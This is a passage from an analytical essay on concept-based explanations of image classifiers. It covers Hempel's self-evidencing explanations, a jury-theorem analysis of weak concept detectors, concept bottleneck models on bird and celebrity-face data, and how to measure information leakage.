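Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, had named such explanations "self-evidencing" in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). The event they explain is all the evidence for one of their premises, or an indispensable part of it. Hempel's example is a star whose spectrum has dark lines at certain wavelengths. The explanation is that the star's atmosphere contains elements such as hydrogen and calcium, whose atoms absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may also be the only evidence that these elements are there.

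Hempel answers the charge of circularity by distinguishing two uses of the same argument, proving that the lines exist and explaining why they do. If astronomers inferred the star's composition from the lines, they cannot use the composition to convince someone who doubts that the lines exist. But anyone who asks why the lines are there already accepts that they are, so the explanation does not have to prove it. Its premises are only about the atmosphere and the laws of absorption.

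Such an explanation may still have weak support. The lines are strong evidence for hydrogen only because accepted theory implies that they occur *only if* hydrogen is present. Hempel also discusses a case where no accepted theory provides such a link. Intense ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in only some people, so a full explanation of one patient's cancer has to assume that the patient was sensitive to radiation. If the cancer is the only sign of this sensitivity, no one could have known about it beforehand. Hempel notes that researchers might one day find an independent test for it. Comparing bedrooms with and without beds is such a test for a bed detector.

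Lipton argues that self-evidencing explanations, such as the redshift example, count against the view that we understand an event when we have a good reason to believe it happened. If the redshift is our reason for believing that the galaxy is receding, the recession cannot also be our reason for believing in the redshift. Lipton prefers the view that explanations usually give causes. The recession causes the redshift, whichever we discover first. The redshift is evidence of the recession but does not cause it, so it does not explain why the galaxy recedes.

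Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* allows causes that are hard to observe to explain effects that are easy to observe, even though it requires the premises of a scientific demonstration to be "better known" than its conclusion. Aristotle distinguishes two senses of this phrase. Things close to perception are better known to us, while general causes, which are far from perception, are better known by nature. In his example, the planets' nearness explains why they do not twinkle. We can see that they do not twinkle and infer that they are near, but this argument proves only that they are near, not why they are near. To explain the lack of twinkling, we have to start from the nearness.

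Aristotle also says that a person with scientific knowledge must be more convinced of the first premises than of what follows from them. Taken alone, this would support a rule against uncertain explanatory terms. Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on *Posterior Analytics*, reads Aristotle more mildly, as describing how to present a completed science, not how to discover one. On that reading, the requirement would not yet apply to concept-based explanation, which is still at the stage of discovery.

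Cohen also points out that if two properties always occur together, one can validly infer either from the other, but the inference does not show which is the cause. Similarly, if beds and bedrooms nearly always occur together in a dataset of photographs, each predicts the other, and the correlation alone does not show which the network detects first.

### Causes in the world and signals in a model

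A galaxy recedes whether or not anyone can detect its motion. Some explanations of a classifier's output also rely on causes that exist whether or not anyone can detect them. For example, one explanation might be that a photograph shows a bed and the pixels showing it raised the score for "bedroom". This can be true even if every available bed detector is poor, and even if the researcher only guessed that there was a bed because the model's output was "bedroom".

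"The model used bed" is a stronger claim. It means that the model contained a signal for beds before it made the prediction, and that the prediction depended on that signal. Detecting beds is therefore part of the process being explained. An astronomer who infers a galaxy's recession from its redshift does not change the order of events in the galaxy. But if a model computes its bed score from its evidence for "bedroom", the explanation has the order of events in the model backwards. The bed score then did not cause that evidence, however reliably it indicates beds. Hempel's defence permits circularity in the researcher's evidence, but it does not justify an explanation that reverses the order of the computation.

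Researchers could in principle infer a hidden signal from its effects, as astronomers infer hydrogen, but they would need a theory implying that a network outputs "bedroom" only if it has a bed signal. No such theory exists, and human vision suggests that a network could produce that output in other ways. *Biologically Inspired Scene Context for Object Detection Using a Single Instance* describes experiments suggesting that people can recognise a scene from its overall layout without necessarily identifying the objects in it. According to *Beyond minutiae* (2025), people categorise natural scenes very accurately even in 32 × 32 pixel images, which lack fine detail.

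Networks may work differently from people, but a network that relies on beds and one that relies on layout would both label an ordinary bedroom correctly, so the label is no evidence for either mechanism. Woodward's *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* (2024) argues more generally that a hypothesis's ability to explain something is no reason to think it true. We need further evidence to distinguish it from its rivals.

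### Fifteen weak detectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a "necessary (albeit not sufficient)" condition for a correct explanation, and they recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. The advice seems sensible, because a prediction that relies on detecting a bed should be no more reliable than that detection.

For a single concept, this is correct. Suppose a score responds to beds and carries no other information about the scene. If α is the share of bedrooms that contain a bed and β the share of other scenes that do, then

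AUC for bedrooms = 0.5 + (α − β) × (AUC for beds − 0.5)

Since α − β is at most 1, the score cannot separate bedrooms from other scenes better than it separates images with beds from images without them. If 90% of bedrooms and 5% of other scenes contain beds, a score with an AUC of 0.88 for beds has an AUC of 0.82 for bedrooms.

With several concepts, the rule fails. Take fifteen kinds of object, each of which appears in 90% of bedrooms and 10% of other scenes, and give each a detector that is right about its object 75% of the time. A detector's output then matches the scene in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images. Let the classifier output "bedroom" whenever at least eight of the fifteen detectors respond. If the objects and the detectors' errors are independent within each kind of scene, the probability that the classifier is right is

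Σ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95, summed from k = 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k detectors are right. The classifier uses nothing but the object detectors and is right 95% of the time, although each detector is right about its own object only 75% of the time. Every concept would fail the proposed rule, yet an explanation that named the fifteen objects would be true by construction.

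This is an instance of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) states the theorem for binary classifiers and proves that, when both classes are equally common, no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors.

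The 95% is an average over images, and how far to trust a single prediction depends on the margin of the vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are known. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the winning side leads by d votes, that probability is 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)ᵈ). When fifteen detectors split 11 to 4, it is 99.7%. When they split 8 to 7, which happens for about 12% of images, it is 70%, no better than a single detector.

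A detector can also gain accuracy by copying the class. In this example, a bed detector that ignored the bed and repeated the majority's verdict would be right about beds 87% of the time instead of 75%. If all fifteen detectors did this, a majority would have no independent evidence left to combine.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption for detectors that process the same photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and circumstances. In a dark or blurred photograph, the detectors for beds, lamps and curtains may fail together.

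Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a simple model of this problem. An "opinion leader" forms a judgement, and each voter adopts it with probability π and otherwise judges alone. For photographs, the leader could be a shared cue such as the colour of the light. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between the errors of any two voters is π². Applied to the fifteen detectors, the model gives these results:

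| Correlation between errors | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.04 | 90% |
| 0.09 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 73% |

At a correlation of 0.25, the fifteen detectors together are barely better than one, and adding more would not help. When the shared cue is misleading, each detector is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − π), which drops below one half once the correlation exceeds about 0.08. Beyond that point, a very large group almost always agrees with the cue, so its accuracy falls towards the cue's accuracy of 70%.

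Correlations this high do occur. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models that judged the same items. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Object detectors that use the same activations share more than separate language models do, so their errors could be at least as correlated.

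However, an average correlation does not determine how much the majority gains. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in the accuracy of their majorities, and that negative dependence can even improve that accuracy. For example, two detectors complement each other if one fails mainly on close-ups and the other mainly on wide shots.

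The shared cue could also be the scene itself. Karge's formula assumes a leader no better than the voters, but suppose the cue is a layout signal that identifies bedrooms 97% of the time. If every object detector repeated this signal, their majority would identify the scene correctly 97% of the time instead of 95%, without depending on objects. High accuracy for the class therefore doesn't show that the object scores are independent evidence, because they may all repeat the output of one good scene detector.

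### What the concepts must provide together

The rule that each concept must be more learnable than the class is therefore false, but a related requirement on the whole set of concepts is true. If a model computes its prediction from the concept signals c₁, …, cₖ and nothing else, then

I(class; prediction) ≤ I(class; c₁, …, cₖ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Computation cannot add information about the class that the signals lack. Any single signal may be weak, and may even be useless without the others, but together they must carry the information on which the prediction depends.

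Researchers can test this by training a new predictor on the signals alone. If the explanation is right, the model's outputs are a function of the signals, so the predictor should reproduce them, including the wrong ones. If the best predictor they can find matches only 80% of the outputs, the model probably uses something else, although a better predictor might exist. A good match does not confirm the explanation, since fifteen copies of the bedroom score would also produce one.

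The test has to use the model's own signals rather than human labels for the objects. In the fifteen-object example, a majority vote over the objects actually present identifies the scene more than 99.9% of the time. The classifier is wrong in 5% of cases, and an explanation based on human labels would miss nearly all of these errors because they come from the detectors. A user who wants to know why the model made a mistake needs to know what it detected, which may differ from what the photograph shows.

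Each concept must still be detectable to some degree from the model's activations, because a signal unrelated to beds on the images in question cannot be a bed signal. But the learnability of the class doesn't set the threshold. Training on scenes also rewards only distinctions that help tell scenes apart. A signal that responds to beds in bedrooms but not in hospital wards could be very useful to a scene classifier, but it would perform poorly in a test on beds of every kind.

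### From a detectability gap to evidence of use

Two inferences from a gap are valid. If an explanation names one concept, and the model's score for that concept has a lower AUC than its score for the class on the same images, then either the explanation is incomplete or the concept score carries extra information about the class. If all the concept signals together lack information that the prediction contains, the model uses something the explanation omits.

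The gap that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured does not directly support either conclusion, because they compared the classifier with detectors they had trained separately. It gives some reason to look for missing concepts and copied scores, but less reason to conclude that the model does not use the concept at all, since networks can use features that a probe can barely read out.

Evidence that a model uses a concept has to come from an intervention. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose generating images with and without a concept and observing how the prediction changes. This would show whether the bed in the picture affects the prediction, but not whether a bed signal is responsible, because removing a bed also changes the layout and textures.

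The researcher could then test the signal by removing the bed from the photograph and running the network again with the supposed bed signal set to its value for the original photograph. If the bedroom score recovers, the signal can carry the bed's effect. A general bedroom signal would pass this test too, so the researcher also has to remove the lamp and the curtains while keeping the bed, which should hardly change a true bed signal.

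Such experiments can miss important concepts when each contributes only a little. In the fifteen-detector classifier, reversing one detector's output changes the predicted label only if the other fourteen are split 7 to 7, which happens in about 6% of images. A researcher who counted changed labels might dismiss each object as irrelevant, although all fifteen count equally and nothing else affects the prediction. Measuring the change in the class score, or switching off several signals at once, works better.

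## Bird species: concept labels derived from the answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from concept scores alone, so researchers don't need a separate experiment to show that it uses them, but they still have to show that the scores track the concepts. The best-known results come from Koh and colleagues, who built bottleneck models for bird species and knee X-rays in 2020. Researchers still test new methods on the group's version of the bird data, in which the species determines every concept label.

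The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs. An image network called Inception-v3 produces a score for each of the 112 yes-or-no attributes, and a single linear layer uses the scores to predict one of the 200 species. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts independently, sequentially and jointly, and compared the results with a standard network that learned only the species. They measured the standard network's concept error with linear probes on its activations.

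| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy here, unlike on the X-rays, and joint training recovers more than half of the lost accuracy. Joint training also gives the lowest concept error, which is surprising because it lets the scores drift away from the concepts to improve the final prediction. The way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels probably explains this result.

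### One vote per species

The original labels are noisy because a single online worker, not a bird expert, judged each attribute of each photograph. One worker might call a belly "red" and another might call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species have after the vote, which left 112 of the original 312.

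After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so the labels fit in a table of 200 species by 112 concepts. A network that recognises the species can supply all 112 labels without separate evidence about the wings, belly or beak.

The vote can even replace a correct observation with a wrong label. If most photographs of a species show a colourful male, a drab female gets the male's labels, and a bird with its wings out of view is labelled with the species' usual wing colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, due to occlusion, sex and age. In these photographs, a detector is marked wrong for responding to the visible plumage instead of recognising the species.

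A rough calculation shows how well a pure lookup would do. The standard network names the right species for 82.5% of photographs, and the lookup then gets every attribute right. For the other 17.5%, it gets wrong only the attributes on which the predicted and true species differ. If each attribute occurs in a fifth of the species, two random species differ on 32% of attributes on average, but networks mostly confuse species that look alike, which probably differ on fewer. If those species differ on 20%, the concept error is 0.175 × 0.20 = 3.5%, practically the same as for the bottleneck models. Their low concept error is therefore no evidence that the detectors respond to wings and beaks.

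Another of Koh and colleagues' experiments counts against a pure lookup, in which a model recognises the species and then reads off its attributes. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared in the same kind of place, such as a forest path. In testing, they reassigned the places so that the background matched the wrong species. The standard network's species error was 62.7%, against 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks, whose concept error was only about 7%. Looking up attributes from the standard network's species predictions would have given a concept error of at least 12%, and probably more, since mistakes caused by the background need not involve similar birds. Their explanation is that many species share each attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds during training. The detectors had evidently learned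 something about plumage that did not depend on recognising the species in the way the standard network does.

The voted labels cannot show how much the models learned. A test within a species needs photographs of that species with and without the attribute, but the vote gave every photograph of a species the same labels. The workers' original labels do vary within a species, but partly because workers disagreed about words like "rufous". Bader and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic birds with swapped attributes. Bottleneck models detected the swapped attributes less often than chance.

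### How 97% accuracy fits with 2.3% precision

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a median normalised average precision of only 2.3% for bird attributes, while the bottleneck models label about 97% of attributes correctly. Both figures can be right because they use different base rates and come from different detectors.

An attribute is present in roughly a fifth of the photographs on average, so a detector that labels every attribute absent is about 80% accurate. Koh and colleagues give a higher average ratio of absent to present labels, about nine to one, but rare attributes inflate an average of ratios. A base rate near 20% fits their error rates and F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The bottleneck models have an average F1 of 0.92, and the linear probes 0.77. The table shows how two hypothetical detectors with those scores perform when the base rate falls to 1/200, the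 rate Ramaswamy and colleagues used.

| Precision and recall at a base rate of 20% | Accuracy at 20% | Precision at 1/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, like the bottleneck models | 96.8% | 19% |
| 77%, like the linear probes | 90.8% | 6% |

The change in base rate explains most, but not all, of the contrast, and neither detector has become worse. Precision at one threshold also differs from average precision, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used simpler detectors, linear models on features learned from general objects. Their median of 2.3% corresponds to a weak AUC of about 0.76 if the scores follow normal distributions of equal spread.

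### When a detour through concepts should help

Koh and colleagues also analyse a simple case mathematically, to see when a model learns faster by way of concepts than directly. The input X has d dimensions, there are k concepts, and everything is linear:

C = XB + noise with variance σ_C² in each concept

Y = Cb + noise with variance σ_Y²

A direct model has to estimate d weights from data in which both kinds of noise blur the target. With n training examples, its excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible predictor) is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. An independent bottleneck estimates the concepts from the input, which contributes about dσ_C²/n. It then estimates only k weights from concepts to target, which contributes at most kσ_Y²/n. For large n, the bottleneck's excess error relative to the direct model's is therefore at most

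((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Suppose there are 20 input dimensions for every concept. If the concept noise has a tenth of the variance of the label noise, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 14% of the direct model's. If it has ten times the variance, the bound is 91%, and predicting concepts first brings almost no benefit. Concepts thus speed up learning when they are few and can be predicted from the input with little noise.

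The advantage is only in how fast the models learn, since both approach the same best predictor as the data grow. The analysis also excludes cases where concepts are harder to detect than the class. If the input has variance σ_X² in each dimension, the input accounts for a share σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_C²) of the variance of each concept, but only σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_C² + σ_Y²) of the variance of the target, so the target is never easier to detect than a concept. This follows from a simplifying assumption that the concepts depend on perpendicular directions of the input, so their evidence does not overlap. In the earlier example of fifteen object detectors, the scene was easier to detect than any object because the objects' evidence did overlap.

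On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as the standard network trained on all of it, which is the kind of benefit the formula describes. On the birds, the standard network and the joint bottleneck outperformed the other bottlenecks at every training set size. The formula assumes that the concepts generate the label with some added noise, but in the bird data the species label generates the attributes.

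### Scores that carry more than their concept

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage, the extra information about the class in a concept score, as

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the class and I is mutual information. If the 200 species are equally common, identifying one takes 7.6 bits. An attribute that a fifth of the species share provides 0.72 bits. A score for that attribute leaks if it provides more, for instance because it is slightly higher for ravens than for crows. A score can also leak information about other concepts, and the definition is the same with another concept in place of Y.

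*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) in which a bottleneck model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always absent and contained no information. The model was still right about 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the task with a different final classifier, they got 67%. After they rounded each concept score to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

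The scores leak because they record how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present for the upper two clusters, and the class alternates from one cluster to the next. Knowing whether the concept is present does not help predict the class. But a score that increases with height separates all four clusters, and a classifier that used such scores reached 86% accuracy, compared with 49.5% with rounded scores.

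*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so one score could in principle encode the whole image. In one experiment, a model has to name the shape of a computer-generated object using concepts such as the object's size and colour. These concepts reveal almost nothing about the shape, yet the model names it correctly every time. When Almudévar and colleagues penalised any information in a score beyond its concept, accuracy dropped to 30% at the strongest penalty, close to guessing among four shapes.

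Rounding the scores is a simple remedy, but sources disagree about whether it stops all leakage. Lockhart and colleagues hold that it does. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues as finding that rounded scores still leak, though less. The second view is more plausible in general, because a detector's mistakes can also identify a class. If the "black wings" detector wrongly fires on one brown species, its yes-or-no answers help identify that species.

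Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of points whose concept no one could determine. Rounded scores gave 52% accuracy on it. The researchers then switched off random parts of the concept network, rounded its output, and averaged the results over many runs. This restored a measure of uncertainty and raised accuracy to 95%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at 50%. Graded scores can therefore be legitimate, and a test for leakage has to distinguish uncertainty about a concept from extra information about the class.

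### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues measure the information that the scores add about the class once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ,C)

H stands for the remaining uncertainty about the class. Estimating it takes two classifiers, one trained to predict the class from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. If the second classifier assigns clearly higher probabilities to the correct classes, the scores leak. On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimate fell as the leakage fell in nearly all settings. But its size depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates on small datasets were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The estimate is therefore better for comparing models than for showing that a model has no leakage.

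A simpler check is to shuffle a concept's scores among images that have the same true value for that concept, then recompute the predictions. If the scores contain only the concept and random error, accuracy should barely change. If it drops, the final layer was relying on differences between scores that the concept does not explain. Legitimate uncertainty about the concept can also cause a drop, when the concept is harder to see in some classes than in others.

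On the full bird data, the conditional measure fails for a reason unrelated to sample size. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the 112 voted attributes fully identify the species, because each species has its own profile. H(Y | C) is therefore zero, and the scores cannot reduce it, whatever they contain. The definition for single concepts has a related flaw. If a detector recognises the species and outputs the voted attribute, its output contains exactly as much information about the species as the voted label. The detector does not leak by this definition and passes the shuffling check, but explaining the species by its output would be circular.

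Leakage and circularity are therefore different faults. Leakage concerns how much information a score contains, and circularity concerns where that information comes from. In the bedroom example, the copying detector has both faults, because some bedrooms lack beds and the detector's output reveals more about the room than the presence of a bed would. The vote within species allows one fault to occur without the other.

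Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage on the bird data by training models on twelve groups of attributes and testing how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the fifteen withheld groups, beyond what the twelve imply. The reduction was 3.8% for an ordinary bottleneck, the same as for a standard network. Their strictest penalty lowered it to 2.4%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The penalty also lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while concept accuracy hardly changed, from 96.3% to 95.8%. The leaked information is small by this measure, but some of the model's species accuracy appears to depend on it.

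### Testing where the evidence comes from

Because of this circularity, we need tests that trace a concept score back to the image. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps for the concept scores of bottleneck models. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that a model can predict concepts accurately while relying on features that don't belong to them. Saliency maps have known weaknesses, so this result is more a reason for suspicion than a measurement.

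Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced the maps with experiments. They start from the idea that a concept such as "black crown" has a local region, the smallest part of the image that suffices to determine it. Changes elsewhere should not affect its score. They test this in three ways:

- They search for the change outside the region that alters the score most, with no requirement that the resulting image look natural.
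- They compare the image with other real images in which the concept has the same value, and record the largest difference in score.
- They cover the region of an unrelated concept with a constant colour, and separately cover the concept's own region. Only the latter should have much effect.

Raman and colleagues conclude that many bottleneck models used in practice fail such tests because their detectors cannot always distinguish between concepts. Some models fail even on artificial images with no misleading correlations.

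Masking is the most informative test for circularity. A detector that infers the crown's colour from the species would barely respond to a covered crown, because the rest of the bird still identifies the species. Failures on the other tests are harder to interpret. A detector can fail the search for the worst change even if it uses the crown in ordinary photographs, because neural networks are notoriously sensitive to changes designed to mislead them. It can also fail the comparison between real images because it is unreliable, even if it uses the right part of the image.

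The voted labels encourage this failure. A photograph in which a leaf hides the crown is still labeled "black crown", so training penalizes a detector that needs to see the crown. We should not expect a model trained on these labels to detect a concept from the part of the image where it belongs.

### Corrections that give away the species

The vote also affects interventions, which many researchers treat as the main evidence that a bottleneck model uses its concepts properly. To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replace predicted attributes with the voted ones when the body part is visible. They call the results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike. Each correction also gives the model part of the right species' profile. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the final layer learned in training to use such a profile, not that the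 model's own scores came from the plumage.

Recent models are very good at using these hints. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), species accuracy rises from 72.4% to 96.9% after five corrections, compared with 76.8% for a bottleneck with yes-or-no scores. Park's model sorts images into unlabelled groups, each with a typical combination of attributes. Each correction changes the probabilities of the groups, which changes the probabilities of all the other attributes. One group consists of uniformly black birds, 56% of them Brewer's blackbirds.

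Before training, Park forms the groups from the attribute labels alone, without species labels. However, all birds of a species have identical attribute labels, and the bird model has 200 groups, as many as there are species. By design, then, the model infers attributes from something close to the species. This is sensible if the aim is to identify a bird with a few questions, but it makes the attribute scores poor independent evidence for the species. A high score for "black throat" may be based on the bird's black crown and the kind of bird that usually has a black throat.

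Researchers can more easily judge whether corrections work for the right reason when they know the rule connecting concepts to classes, as in experiments with synthetic images.

### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. In most applications the vocabulary is incomplete. If no one has labelled scales, a model limited to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects everything else. Leakage can fill the gap, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires that the part of the representation outside the concepts, R, retain what the image X reveals about the class beyond the concepts:

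I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C)

Localisation requires each concept's information to be in its own component, so that a person can correct one concept without destroying the information about the others. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong class predictions when every concept is set to its true value.

The main experiment uses only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. With these, an independent bottleneck identifies 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model that adds 500 unlabelled units to the 22 concept scores, trained with the new term, identifies 73.3%. The two models detect the concepts almost equally well, with mean AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

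The argument about accuracy is sound, because a prediction computed from the concepts alone cannot contain more information about the species than the concepts do. But it only supports adding an openly declared channel for the extra information, as the hybrid model does with units that no one presents as concepts. It gives no reason to accept leakage in the concepts themselves, such as a "black wings" score that also encodes beak shape.

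Espinosa Zarlenga also gives good evidence that leakage need not prevent interventions from working. With the incomplete vocabulary, several leaky models hardly improved when someone corrected their concepts, and some improved only after training with the new term. The hybrid model eventually surpassed the independent bottleneck's accuracy with all 22 attributes corrected.

Another result, though, weakens the link between interventions and understanding. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, chose 22 of its units, and overwrote them with true attribute values during training, without ever requiring the network to predict the attributes. Correcting those units still raised the network's accuracy, although they detected their attributes with a mean AUC of only 0.81. Successful correction is therefore evidence that a network can use correct concept values to predict the class, but how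 well it detects those concepts in images needs a separate test.

The defence is weakest as a claim about explanation. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compares the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in the hybrid model to the five in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five are the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting values. Without the new training term, the overlap is 2.0. This shows that the hybrid model gives concepts a similar order of importance, but the comparison leaves out hundreds of smaller weights, which together can decide a prediction. On at least a quarter of all photographs, the hybrid model is right and the independent bottleneck is wrong, most likely because the hybrid model uses information outside the 22 concepts.

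Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the vocabulary is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why a model gives its answer. Twenty-two attributes may not explain why a bird belongs to its species, whichever model one uses. But the independent bottleneck's output depends only on its 22 scores, so they account for every answer it gives, including the wrong ones. The hybrid model's output does not depend only on its concept scores, so a reader who knows all 22 may still be unable to predict its answer.

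Espinosa Zarlenga is right that complaints about lost interpretability are empty unless someone states what would count as a loss. One criterion is the test of the whole set of concepts from the redshift discussion, which trains a new predictor on the concept scores alone and counts how many of the model's outputs it reproduces. If this number were published with each of a hybrid model's explanations, readers could see how partial the explanation is. They still couldn't tell whether the model inferred "black wings" from the wings, because benign leakage restricts where a model stores information about a concept but not how it obtains that information.

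## Celebrity faces: correct labels from poorly detected concepts

The bird models depend on attribute labels that people added to thousands of photographs. Few datasets have such labels, and collecting them is expensive, so researchers began to label images with vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of bottleneck models, covers more than 100 papers published by 2025 and links part of the field's growth to vision-language models. Cheap labels make it possible to build a bottleneck model for almost any subject, but the quality of the concepts is then limited by how accurately the vision-language model labels the images.

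### How a machine labels concepts

One method scores concepts by image-text similarity. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns images and phrases into vectors of the same length. It was trained on captioned images to give matching pairs similar vectors. The score for "wearing a necktie" is the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and the phrase's vector. LaBo feeds these scores directly into the final classifier, while the label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM) trains a layer to reproduce them.

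In the other method, a researcher gives a model each photograph, asks whether it contains a necktie, and uses the yes-or-no answers as training labels. The system VLG-CBM does something similar with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes.

Developers often let a language model write the vocabulary too, by asking it which features help to recognise each class. An appendix to *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists some concepts that passed the filters of published bird models, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". No detector can find a voice in a photograph, but CLIP still returns a similarity score for it, which the final classifier can use.

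### High label scores with low concept scores

Debole and colleagues wanted to know how good the concepts in such models are. They gave every model the same human-written vocabulary, so that they could compare its concept scores with human labels. They used three datasets:

- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The models predict the person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as "goatee", "heavy makeup" and "wearing necktie".
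- Shapes3d consists of computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. The models decide whether the object is a red pill, using 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes.
- CUB is the bird dataset, with its 200 species and 112 attributes.

One model learned from human concept labels, and the other four learned from machine labels. One of those four was a simple baseline, for which a small vision-language model, LLaVA-Phi3, answered questions about each training image. The table gives the F1 score for the final label, followed by the concept score.

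| Source of concept labels | CelebA | Shapes3d | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA's answers | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| CLIP similarity (LaBo) | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| CLIP similarity (LF-CBM) | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

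On the celebrity faces, all four machine-labelled models predict the label at least as well as the human-labelled one, but their concept scores are much lower. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of the paper that label and concept scores are negatively correlated across the models trained on CelebA. On Shapes3d, LF-CBM finds red pills almost perfectly, although its concept score is 0.31.

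Some of the disagreement on faces may come from the human labels. People also disagree about terms in the vocabulary such as "attractive", "big lips" and "pointy nose". Shapes3d doesn't have this ambiguity, because the program that drew each scene also recorded its colours and shapes.

### What a concept score of 0.32 means

Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the AUC averaged over all concepts, and neither version of the paper mentions any rescaling. A score of 0.32, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, would mean that the detectors rank images backwards, and reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.68. A single badly worded concept could produce such a low score, but an average over 39 concepts seems very unlikely to.

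Shapes3d allows a rough check because every scene has one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so 5 of the 42 concepts are present and the average base rate is 12%. LLaVA's labels for these scenes have 13% precision and 13% recall, about what answers unrelated to the image would achieve. A model trained on these labels should have an AUC near 0.5, but the reported score is 0.17.

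The numbers would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about the base rate, or as AUCs rescaled so that guessing scores 0, though both readings are conjectures. Under either one, the order of the models stays the same and the human-labelled detectors are far ahead. But the table doesn't show that the machine-labelled detectors are worse than chance, or how much better than chance they are.

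The quality of the annotators' labels is separate evidence for the same conclusion. LLaVA, the best annotator on the faces, had an average precision of 69% and a recall of 67%.

### Annotators that know the answer

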